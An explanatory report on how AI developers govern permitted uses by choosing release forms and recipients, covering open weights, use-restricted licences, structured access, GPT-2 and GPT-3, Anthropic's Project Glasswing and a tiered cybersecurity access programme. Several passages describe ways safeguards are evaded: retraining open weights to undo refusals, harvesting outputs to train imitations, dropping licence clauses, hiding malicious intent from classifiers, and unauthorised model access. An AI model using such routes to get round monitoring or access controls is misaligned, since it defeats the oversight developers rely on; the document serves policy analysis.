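# How AI developers set a model's permitted uses by choosing who receives it

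## Who decides what an AI model is used for

A general-purpose AI model, such as one from OpenAI or Anthropic, can draft a letter, summarise a court judgment, write a program or search someone else's program for security flaws. Someone has to decide which of these things it may do, and for whom. A permitted use is a purpose for which the developer allows a recipient to use the model. The developer seldom decides alone what the model is used for, because another organisation often builds it into a product and a person then types the requests.

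A developer, its customer and the user can each decide part of what a model is used for, as a small case from 2021 shows. OpenAI let outside companies build products on GPT-3, its text-generating model. It did not want them to offer open-ended chatbots, but its documentation indicated that a chatbot confined to mathematics would probably be allowed. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how a company could keep to that limit. The company would put a few sample exchanges before every user's question, including one in which the chatbot declined a question about an American election, in the hope that the model would follow the same pattern. OpenAI therefore chose the kind of product, the company chose the subject, and the user chose the question. Because the model ran on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI could also read what the company sent to it and notice if the chatbot grew broader than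 promised.

### Four forms of release

A developer can publish some components of an AI system, such as its code or training data, and keep others back. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) therefore argues that sorting models into "open" and "closed", as public debate tends to do, is too crude. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) likewise examines which groups get which kind of access to which part. The weights, the numbers that training produces, matter most for permitted uses because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

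A developer has four main options for releasing a model. It can publish the weights for anyone to download (open weights). It can keep the weights and let the public send requests through an interface, under a usage policy. It can share the model only with recipients it has approved, on conditions it sets (controlled distribution). It can also decide not to release the model at all.

| Form of release | Who sets the permitted uses | Who can check them | Who can reverse the decision |
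|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The developer on paper, through a licence; in practice whoever runs a copy | Whoever runs the copy; outsiders only if the results surface | Nobody, once copies circulate |
| Public interface with a usage policy | The developer; a company building a product can narrow them further | The developer, by monitoring requests and answers | The developer, by closing accounts or changing the rules |
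| Approved partners only | The developer, in its terms with each partner | The developer if partners work through its interface; mainly the partner if it holds a copy | The developer, though a partner with a copy may keep it |
| No release | The developer | The developer's own staff | The developer, by releasing the model later |

Unlike other ways of giving access to a model, releasing its weights openly is permanent. People can keep sharing downloaded copies indefinitely, as Kembery and colleagues point out, and the developer can no longer see who is using the model or how. Not everyone can afford to run it, however. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least $200,000 worth of specialised chips. That cost excludes people with little money, whatever their purpose, but does not stop a well-funded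 attacker.

Withholding a model also has drawbacks. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, observed that it prevents outside researchers from studying the model well enough to ensure its safety and leaves its beneficial applications unused. He connected the choice with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent. A developer that has not released the weights can respond to harmful effects by withdrawing the model or narrowing what it offers.

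### What a licence can forbid

A developer that publishes weights can still try to limit their use through the licence. But most such developers borrow open-source licensing from ordinary software, and it does not allow such limits. Clause 6 of the Open Source Definition, maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative, forbids licences from restricting anyone's use of a program "in a specific field of endeavor". Clause 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains that clause 6 is meant to stop licensors from shutting out commercial users, and clause 5 to draw in the widest range of contributors. These reasons have little to do with danger, but the clauses make no exception for harmful fields, so a licence that barred weapons research would fail the definition, as would one that barred business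 use.

Responsible-AI licences prohibit specific uses of software or models. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued that developers should write forbidden uses into the licence, where a court could enforce them, as a complement to legislation. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023, including those for the language models BLOOM and Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The same group ran a public tool for drafting these licences, with ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. The most common clauses barred deceiving people, breaking the law, and making or spreading malware.

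Licences with use restrictions remain a minority. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found that, of the almost 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, 12.1% had licences with use restrictions and 61.5% had open-source licences. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the site's 500 most-downloaded open-weight models and found an acceptable-use policy for 21.2% and a permissive open-source licence for 61.4%.

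It is doubtful that the restrictions bind anyone. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that such a licence depends on copyright, which probably does not cover model weights. The developer must then rely on contract, which binds only those who dealt with the developer. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have also been sceptical of terms that were placed behind a link and that nobody actively accepted. Some developers weaken their position further. Alibaba, for example, distributes its Qwen models under permissive licences and publishes a separate usage policy that the models' documentation does not mention. Because the licences already grant broad rights without conditions on use, the policy adds little that a court could enforce.

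Restrictions also disappear when people reuse models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that in 35.5% of cases where programmers built a model into an application, they dropped restrictive clauses by relicensing on permissive terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports the same shift towards permissive licences among models adapted from other models, and infers that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Violations are also hard to detect. A scanner can find that software contains a licensed model, but it may not reveal what someone does with the software, and McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking".

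When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use. There was an obvious test case, because people had breached the licences of image generators by making sexual pictures of others without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the operators of websites that offered such images. Henderson and Lemley see some benefit in private terms being weak, since the same terms can discourage good-faith research and keep out competitors. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses to forbid. A licence probably still influences companies that have a reputation and a legal department, but it offers little protection against someone who intends harm and works in secret.

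### Structured access

Shevlane's alternative is structured access, in which the developer keeps the model and lets people use it through an interface the developer controls. In his account, the developer must both restrict how people use the model and prevent them from escaping the restriction by modifying or reproducing the model.

A developer can restrict how its model is used through software, such as a filter that discards certain answers, or through the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients can vet applicants and reject those who want it for diagnosis, without removing medicine from the training data. Both kinds of restriction fail if users can get a copy of the model's weights, because they can retrain the model to do what the developer trained it to refuse, or pass it to people the developer would have rejected. Users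 without the weights can still collect the model's answers in bulk and train an imitation on them, so Shevlane suggests capping the number of requests.

Shevlane also explains why publishing only part of a model does not achieve the same end. Information about how to do something has many uses, and no amount of it enables only the good ones. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the final code it needed to produce text. Users either got no text at all or found substitute code online and got the full chatbot working. Developers can protect a copy that runs on the user's own hardware, for example by encrypting the weights, but he considers this difficult and treats the remotely hosted model as the standard form.

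One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer, which may have a commercial interest in which uses are permitted. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets each user use it as they choose but gives them no say over how others use it. Wide availability also does not necessarily favour the weak. Handcuffs are easy to buy, but they mostly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them. The reply shows that open weights are not the same as shared control, but it does not justify leaving the decision with the developer. Shevlane himself wants governments or independent bodies to take part in it.

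### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI had tried both approaches by the time Shevlane wrote. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in stages, from smallest to largest, because it feared that people would use it for disinformation. A version with 124 million parameters (individual weights) came out in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with about 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the intervals as time to weigh the risks and benefits of each size.

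Before the full model was public, OpenAI gave four research organisations access to it, each for a particular study. Cornell University examined whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might misuse the model. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied the detection of machine-written text. OpenAI also published a non-commercial legal agreement that other organisations could use to share models in this way.

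OpenAI considered its partners' research when deciding whether to release the full model. Readers in Cornell's survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release. Middlebury found a reason for caution, which was that the model could produce propaganda for extremist positions with further training. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse and released the model. By August it had in any case spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Shevlane classes the episode as selective disclosure rather than structured access, because the smaller versions were worse at all tasks, including harmless ones, and people could modify them freely.

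When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and offered an API, an interface through which other companies' programs send text to the model and receive its reply. OpenAI gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model, and an API let OpenAI respond to misuse in a way that open-sourcing did not. OpenAI had to approve every application before it went live, and its reviewers asked who the end users were, how open-ended the product was and how its makers would deal with misuse. They considered extracting keywords generally safe, did not allow sending spam, and judged writing social media posts case by case.

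OpenAI later dropped the review. In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) abolished the waiting list but kept the review; the company told Axios, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021), that it had found very little misuse. According to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), developers no longer had to wait for approval from October 2022. From November 2022 they no longer had to register their applications either, because OpenAI would look for violations by automated and manual monitoring. This let far more products launch without delay, but a harmful one could run until somebody noticed it. OpenAI still uses advance approval in exceptional cases. Under the policy in force since 20 November 2026, it may exempt a specific partner from certain prohibitions, but only for the approved use and under the agreed conditions.

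### One request under each form of release

Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, one that serves both protective and harmful ends. Suppose someone asks a model to find a security flaw in a widely used web server, the program that delivers a website's pages to visitors. The same words may come from the server's maintainers, who need to know about the flaw to repair it, or from an attacker, who can use it to break into any site that has not yet installed the repair.

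When a model's weights are open, a person can run it on their own hardware and ask it to find flaws in software. The licence may prohibit making malware, but looking for a flaw is not yet making malware, and nobody monitors what the person does. If the model refuses, the person can retrain it. A software maintainer can do the same, and can use the model to examine unpublished code without showing that code to another company. The developer cannot take the model back from either of them.

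When a developer offers a model through a public interface, it sets rules for what users may request. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from looking for vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation, but allows security research on systems they own or operate. This distinction is hard to apply to software such as a web server. If the software is free to download, anyone can legitimately test their own copy, and a flaw in that copy will usually be present on every other machine running the same version. Anthropic therefore adds safety classifiers, programs that check requests or answers and block those in forbidden categories. They also block some legitimate work, and the policy accepts that a block does not necessarily mean a violation. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), users need no special approval to review code or patch known problems, but may need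 it to confirm that an attack on a flaw works. Anthropic can suspend an account it suspects of misuse, but the account holder will still know about any flaw they have already found.

Under controlled distribution, the developer considers who is making a request before it considers the wording. It can give the model to the server's maintainers, and to security teams at companies that depend on the server, to find and repair flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how the company did this in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes a similar arrangement, Daybreak Red, in which approved applicants can use specially trained models to reproduce flaws and test attacks with authorisation. If the partners work through the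 developer's interface, the developer can monitor them and end their access. An unapproved independent researcher cannot use the model, even for a good reason.

If the developer doesn't release the model, only its own staff can use it to look for a flaw in a server's software. They might find the flaw and report it to the maintainers, or they might never look, and outsiders couldn't tell which. Withholding the model also doesn't stop other developers from building one that can do the same work. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2, it acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate language models without any release. An attacker could then have such a model before the server's maintainers did.

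## Choosing partners in order to choose uses

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but said it would not release it to the public. The company feared that attackers would use the model to break into computer systems, and that other developers would soon have models that could do the same. It therefore gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software first. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the device and chip makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom; the networking company Cisco; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

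Choosing these partners was an indirect way of choosing uses, because an organisation that maintains software has an obvious reason to repair flaws in it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, calls Glasswing a "differential access program" in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. The model found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and lay in a line of code that automated testing tools had reached five million times. The model could also write exploits, programs that take advantage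 of flaws. According to Anthropic, it did nearly all of this work without human guidance.

ITPro's *Anthropic is worried hackers could abuse its Claude Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for security. Its security ability came from general skill at understanding and writing code, which also makes the model useful for ordinary programming. This makes it hard to remove the dangerous ability and sell the rest. Anthropic experimented with reducing such abilities in Opus 4.7, a model it released to the public. With Mythos Preview it restricted the recipients instead, so no one outside the programme could use the model even for harmless work.

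The company's stated reason was that it lacked safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to develop them on a less capable model and eventually make models as strong as Mythos Preview widely available. In its 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, yet had strong enough safeguards.

Some specialists doubted that the model justified so much caution. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the data-transfer tool curl, saw what the model found in curl's code. In his blog post *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), he attributed the excitement mainly to marketing, though he allowed that the model might do better on other software. The developer Simon Willison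 sided with Anthropic in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

Distinguishing between finding a flaw and exploiting it resolves part of this disagreement. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, tried several models on its own code. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other leading models found a fair number of the same flaws as Mythos Preview, but tended to stop before showing that an attacker could use them. Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious one and prove that the combination worked. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. The scan of curl tested only the search for flaws, so it is weak evidence against the claim that the model is unusually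 good at exploiting them.

### A platform's security team

Anthropic also invited Cloudflare to take part, though it was not one of the eleven named partners. Cloudflare's security team soon ran the model on more than fifty of the company's own code repositories. In earlier trials, an AI agent asked to find the flaws in a whole repository had covered only a tiny part of the code. The team therefore used a harness, a program that divides the work into narrow tasks and gives each to a separate agent.

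One agent reads the repository and describes how the software fits together and where an outsider could send it data. About fifty others then search in parallel, each for one kind of flaw in one part of the code. They produce candidate findings, which are suspected flaws that no person has yet confirmed. Another agent tries to disprove each finding, and the harness merges duplicates. If a flaw is in code that several products share, further agents check whether outside data can reach it in each product. The harness then files a structured report on the remaining findings.

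Cloudflare's staff assessed the flaws and fixed those that needed it. They also tried letting the model write the fixes, called patches, and a few fixed the original flaw but broke something else. Testing is meant to catch this. More than one security team had told Cloudflare that it now aimed to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication. If testing takes a day, a team can meet that target only by skipping the test.

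Cloudflare's use of the model stays narrow because the company owns the code, employs the people who can change it and runs the servers that need the repaired version. It has little reason to look for flaws in unrelated software, and it can make repairs without anyone else's agreement. Oxide, a computer maker that joined in July and uses the later Claude Mythos 5, has the same advantage. *Oxide joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Spring, 2026) quotes co-founder Bryan Cantrill as saying that the company can act quickly because it designed every layer of its machines. A browser maker has less control, because a flaw stays open on each user's computer until the user installs the update.

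### A foundation and its maintainers

The Linux Foundation is a non-profit organisation that supports open-source software, which anyone may use and alter. The maintainers who look after this software are often volunteers, although large companies build products on their work. Zemlin (2026), the foundation's chief executive, wrote in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that the best security tools had been a luxury for organisations with large budgets. He wanted maintainers to get the new ones free.

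Help reached curl indirectly. Anthropic offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation, which left the task to Alpha-Omega, its fund for open-source security. Alpha-Omega's representatives contacted Stenberg, who accepted the offer and signed a contract. Weeks then passed without access, which they blamed on a hiccup. Eventually he was offered a report instead, from a scan of curl by someone who already had the model. This suited him well enough, since he had little time to experiment with the model himself.

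The report arrived on 6 May with five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities. curl's security team spent some hours on them and accepted one, of low severity, which it planned to announce with curl's next release in late June. It also began working through the report's list of ordinary bugs. curl has more than twenty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and other products, and after the release the makers of those products still have to adopt the new version before their customers benefit.

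This route involves more people than Cloudflare's, and any of them can delay it. The maintainers have the least time to spare. According to Stenberg, curl was receiving more than one security report a day from all sources in spring 2026, four to five times the 2024 rate. Some maintainers of other projects asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

In June the Linux Foundation (2026) and a group of companies that included Anthropic and OpenAI set up Akrites to deal with this shortage. Its shared response team coordinates reports of flaws so that maintainers do not receive duplicates, and sends repairs back to the original project on the maintainers' terms. If a critical project has no active maintainer, the team will maintain it as a last resort. The foundation, which began by passing on access to a model, now also organises repairs.

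### How money steers use

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits that participants could spend only on running Mythos Preview. After the trial period, they would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. At these prices, $100 million would pay for four trillion tokens of input or 800 billion tokens of output.

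Suppose a thorough scan of a project requires the model to read 200 million tokens and write 20 million. Reading would cost $5,000 and writing $2,500, for a total of $7,500. A large bank could easily afford this, but a volunteer without a budget would probably not run the scan. Without free credits, the price alone would have limited a programme meant for critical software to the software of wealthy companies.

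Credits encourage partners to use the model heavily, but they do not pay anyone to check or repair what it finds. Cash can pay for that work, but Anthropic donated only $4 million, a twenty-fifth of the maximum value of the credits. Of this, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), both part of the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects.

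The money was still substantial for open-source security, since Alpha-Omega's annual budget is a little over $7 million. The Linux Foundation (2026) had announced in March that a group including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft was giving $12.5 million for work by Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. Some of Alpha-Omega's grants support security engineers who work within a project. Alpha-Omega reported in October that one such grant helped Drupal, a system for building websites, deal with 256 AI-assisted security advisories in five months.

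A donor has less say over how cash is used than over how credits are used. On 7 April the Apache Software Foundation said that Anthropic's donation would help fund its infrastructure, including build systems, security processes and community support. A day later the Apache Software Foundation (2026) launched a $10 million Responsible AI Initiative with an initial $1.75 million. FOSS Force's *Apache Spins Anthropic’s $1.5M Into ‘Responsible AI’ Initiative* reports that this initial sum included Anthropic's donation. The initiative is meant to strengthen the open-source software that AI systems depend on. That may well include security work, but Anthropic had described the donation as a way to help maintainers respond to the new threat.

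In August, Anthropic offered credits again through its Defender Advantage Fund, which provides open-source developers with $35 million in Claude usage credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Maintainers can spend the credits on having a model look for flaws and write patches, but not on hiring people.

### From 50 partners to 200

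Anthropic had about 50 partners in late May and announced roughly 150 more on 2 June. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic chose them. The company wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code "could be catastrophic", and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group filled gaps in the original one, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new partners maintain code that other organisations, including governments, rely on. Each would have to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

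Most of these criteria concern the harm that an attack on the partner would do, so they identify organisations that need the model. Only the security requirements address whether an organisation's staff would use it properly, and Anthropic's announcement did not set out those requirements or explain how the company reached its estimate of 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company also declined to name the new partners, so outsiders could not compare its choices with its criteria.

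A few partners publicly identified themselves. BT was the first British company to join publicly, according to *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (Hale, 2026). The American bank Fifth Third received an invitation, according to *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (PYMNTS, 2026). Cloudflare also joined by invitation, while open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source.

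Location seems to have mattered too, although Anthropic did not list it as a criterion. The new partners came from more than 15 countries. Press reports quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* listed fourteen of them, all friendly to the United States, including Australia, France, India, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic consulted the American government before the expansion, and had argued at the launch that the United States and its allies must keep their lead in AI.

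Anthropic considered 200 partners too few. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. No company could choose that many recipients one by one. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into one tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which security professionals can apply to join.

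### Whether a partner's role predicts its use

Project Glasswing depends on the assumption that an organisation with software to protect will use the model to protect it. Anthropic had to rely heavily on this assumption because Mythos Preview came without the additional safeguards built into its public models. The model refused some requests even without them, but Cloudflare found the refusals inconsistent. In one case, the model declined to look for flaws in a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. The model might have refused a request that went beyond a partner's role, but Anthropic could not have relied on it to do so.

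The permitted uses also extended beyond a partner's own code. Anthropic let partners scan open-source systems and expected some to carry out penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with the owner's consent. Both uses are reasonable because companies depend on open-source software and need to know whether their defences work. But a partner that finds a flaw in shared software also learns how every other organisation using it is vulnerable, including its competitors, until the maintainers repair the flaw. A penetration test can also involve the same steps as a real attack and differ only in the owner's permission.

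Several partners, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, sell security products and can use what they learn from the model to improve those products as well as to defend their own systems. Improving the products is still a protective use, and it may protect more people than scanning the company's own code would. But it also gives the partner a commercial motive, which makes its praise of the model harder to accept as independent. Cloudflare ended its account of Mythos Preview by pointing out that its products apply the kinds of defence it had just recommended. ITPro observed at the launch that independent benchmarks were impossible while access was so limited, although outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute did examine the model.

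The link between role and use weakened in August, when Anthropic announced that Mythos 5's abilities would reach more defenders through its cybersecurity partners' products. A security company's customer is a downstream user, meaning someone outside the developer's staff who uses the model or a product built on it. Anthropic may know a good deal about the security company but very little about the customer. Whether use can still be inferred from role depends on how the partner picks its customers and what its product lets them do.

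Even when an organisation's purpose is clear, individual employees send the requests. A company that sincerely wants to protect its software may still employ someone who would sell the details of a flaw. Contractors can learn these details too. Partners worked with third parties to sort the model's findings, and Anthropic had six outside security firms check flaws in open-source software. These firms have expertise and a reputation to lose, but their staff learn about flaws that nobody has yet repaired. In April, Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) and Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without authorisation, though not for cyberattacks, and that Anthropic was investigating.

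When help passes through a foundation, the developer may not know who receives it. After the scan of curl, someone on Mastodon asked Stenberg whether Anthropic knew he had finally got access to Mythos. He replied, "no idea, probably not". He had received only a report, and a maintainer who wants to repair his own project is a very safe recipient. But if he was right, whoever arranged the scan had chosen a beneficiary without Anthropic's knowledge. A careless intermediary could send a similar report to someone who doesn't help maintain the software.

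A partner's role probably predicts most of what it does with the model. Its own systems would be at risk if attackers learned of their flaws first, and it would lose customers if it misused its access. The developer can also avoid partners with no reputation to lose. But it cannot exclude every careless or dishonest employee of its partners, and more partners will mean more such employees.

### More partners, more chances of a leak

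The effect of numbers is easy to work out with invented figures. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance per year of a leak, meaning that someone without permission gets to use the model through that partner. Suppose also that a leak at one partner makes a leak at another neither more nor less likely. Each partner then has a 99% chance of getting through the year without a leak, and for *n* partners:

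chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each partner independently has a 1% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 partners and about 87% with 200. The average number of leaks per year rises from 0.5 to 2. To keep the overall chance at 39% with 200 partners, the developer would have to reduce each partner's risk to about 0.25%, a quarter of the original level.

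Real partners differ in how well they protect their accounts, and their risks are not independent. Glasswing's participants could reach the model through Anthropic's interface or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a weakness in one service could expose many of them at once. For the same average risk, shared weaknesses make leaks come in clusters. In the extreme case, all 200 partners use one supplier, which has a 1% chance of failing, and face no other risk. The chance of any leak is then only 1%, but a failure exposes all 200.

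The calculation also leaves out the harm from each leak and the good that each partner does. Someone who borrows an account for an afternoon can do less damage than someone who uses it unnoticed for months, though Anthropic can close the account in either case. The additional partners also repair flaws that might otherwise have stayed open. If other developers do produce comparable models within a year, excluding outsiders from this one will matter less each month, but the repairs will still be useful. That is a reason to add partners quickly, provided the developer can detect a leak soon after it begins.

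## Access tiers, contract terms and technical checks

Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's first partners itself, but on 6 October 2026 it began accepting applications for access to its Claude Mythos models through an expanded Cyber Verification Program. Applicants describe their security work and supply evidence, and Anthropic assigns each one an access tier, which determines the activities they may use the model for.

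In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic explained that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cybersecurity work to limit how attackers can use the models. For example, malware analysis may trigger the safety classifiers regardless of who requests it. Before October, the programme offered approved professionals a single level of access to the Opus and Sonnet models, while Mythos went to Glasswing's members. Every tier now includes the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but the classifiers block less in higher tiers.

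### The three tiers

The table below uses some security terms. A red team attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Adversary emulation means imitating a known attacker's methods. Detection engineers write the rules that trigger a network's alarms when there is an intrusion.

| Tier | Activities allowed | Who may apply | Approved users | Evidence required |
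|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security operations, responding to break-ins, analysing malware, detection engineering, sorting and confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations; an individual's approval covers only that person | Proof of identity, and of the business if there is one; a description of the work; for organisations, a statement that they have basic login protections |
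| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, adversary emulation, writing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations only | Up to 75 | The same, plus proof of the team's experience or accreditation and a statement that the organisation has stricter controls, including background checks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only | Up to 25 | Proof of authority to test such systems; an account of the work that Red Team Access does not allow; the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices |

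The first two tiers are hard to separate because Defense Access covers confirming that a flaw is real, but the surest way to do that is often to write an exploit, which falls under Red Team Access. Specialized Access, the top tier, is narrower than its description suggests. Anthropic tells operators of critical infrastructure that Defense Access suits most of them, because running a system such as a power grid does not by itself qualify a company to practise attacks on it. Glasswing's members get Specialized Access to current models without a new review, while new applicants go through an in-depth review that involves the US government.

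No tier permits the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a service so that nobody can use it), damage in the physical world, extortion, election interference, or any request with a stated malicious intent. These are examples, and Anthropic's general usage policy also applies in full. Cycode, a software-security company that joined an earlier version of the programme, described the same division, in which approval can allow dual-use work but not uses such as writing ransomware. The ban on stated malicious intent will catch only careless people, since an attacker can leave out the purpose.

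When Anthropic decides whether to give an organisation access, it considers the stated purpose, whether someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and whether the model's abilities might be diverted to other ends. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Two teams that describe identical work can therefore get different decisions.

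### From application to first request

A large retailer's twenty-person red team might, for example, want to test the company's online shop. An administrator would apply through Anthropic's Verification Portal from the account the team will use, because approval does not carry over to the company's other accounts. To establish who is applying, Anthropic asks for the company's legal name, address and registration number, and for the administrator's passport or a similar document. The administrator may also have to take a live selfie.

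The retailer must then show that it has a red team. According to Anthropic, an in-house team needs proof of the company's wider security programme, such as a certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, or a scheme that has for at least a year paid outsiders who report flaws. The retailer gives the names of the team and its leader, and the approximate number of members. It must also show the team's competence through members' professional certificates, published research or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, for example in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

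Anthropic relies on the retailer's word for other conditions. The retailer attests that its staff use company accounts on devices it controls, that it limits outgoing network connections, and that it runs background checks. It also confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic asks for this confirmation once, in the application, and does not ask to see permission before each test.

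Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though demand has slowed the longer reviews. An applicant that already qualifies for a lower tier can use it in the meantime. Approval takes effect only when an administrator assigns the tier. In Claude Console, Anthropic's platform for developers, the retailer's administrator puts the red team in a separate workspace and switches on the tier there, so employees outside that workspace get the same blocks as before.

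The 75-user limit is technical. Every administrator of the organisation takes up a seat, even those outside the red team, so twenty testers and ten other administrators would use thirty seats. If the company exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within it. The retailer can add a new tester without reapplying, but only from the team named in its application. Defense Access is much looser. On Anthropic's Team plan, which is meant for smaller groups, it applies to every user, so a company's accounts department may also get a model that will analyse malware.

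Once the team starts work, automated checks flag suspicious requests, and by default the programme requires that people can review those flags. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees violations of its policies. Some permitted requests from approved users are still refused because the classifiers make mistakes.

### Whose systems a user may test

By default, approval covers security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, which Anthropic calls internal use. The term also includes looking for flaws in other companies' software under bug bounty programmes, and reporting flaws privately to the maintainers, provided the researcher works independently and not for a client.

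This default rules out most of a penetration-testing firm's business. Such a firm can get Red Team Access with an accreditation, or with evidence that includes two certified testers and a recent client reference. It may then test its own network, but it still needs separate approval to work on clients' systems. Usually it would be approved as a managed service, in which the firm's own staff operate the model and clients receive only the finished work. Anthropic can remove a firm from the programme for serving customers without approval.

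The internal-use rule depends on both contract and software. A retailer using Claude Console can keep customer traffic in a workspace without special access, where Anthropic's systems apply the ordinary blocks. But the workspace setting does not show who owns the code that an employee pastes into a request. If the code is open source, the retailer may have a good reason to examine it, because its shop runs on it. Anthropic can look for signs of misuse in the pattern of requests, such as a sudden interest in a competitor's network, but it would probably have to ask the retailer to explain them.

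### Stored records and login keys

Anthropic needs records of what users asked and what the model answered to notice such a pattern, so it requires data retention from everyone in the programme. The main exception is that organisations already exempt from retention for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without data retention. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

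A good argument for the exemption is that a red team's requests may describe unrepaired flaws, so a store of many companies' requests would be very useful to a thief. But a classifier that checks each request as it arrives may miss a plan spread over several weeks of harmless-looking steps, and without records an investigator cannot reconstruct it later. Anthropic presumably trusts the exempt organisations more.

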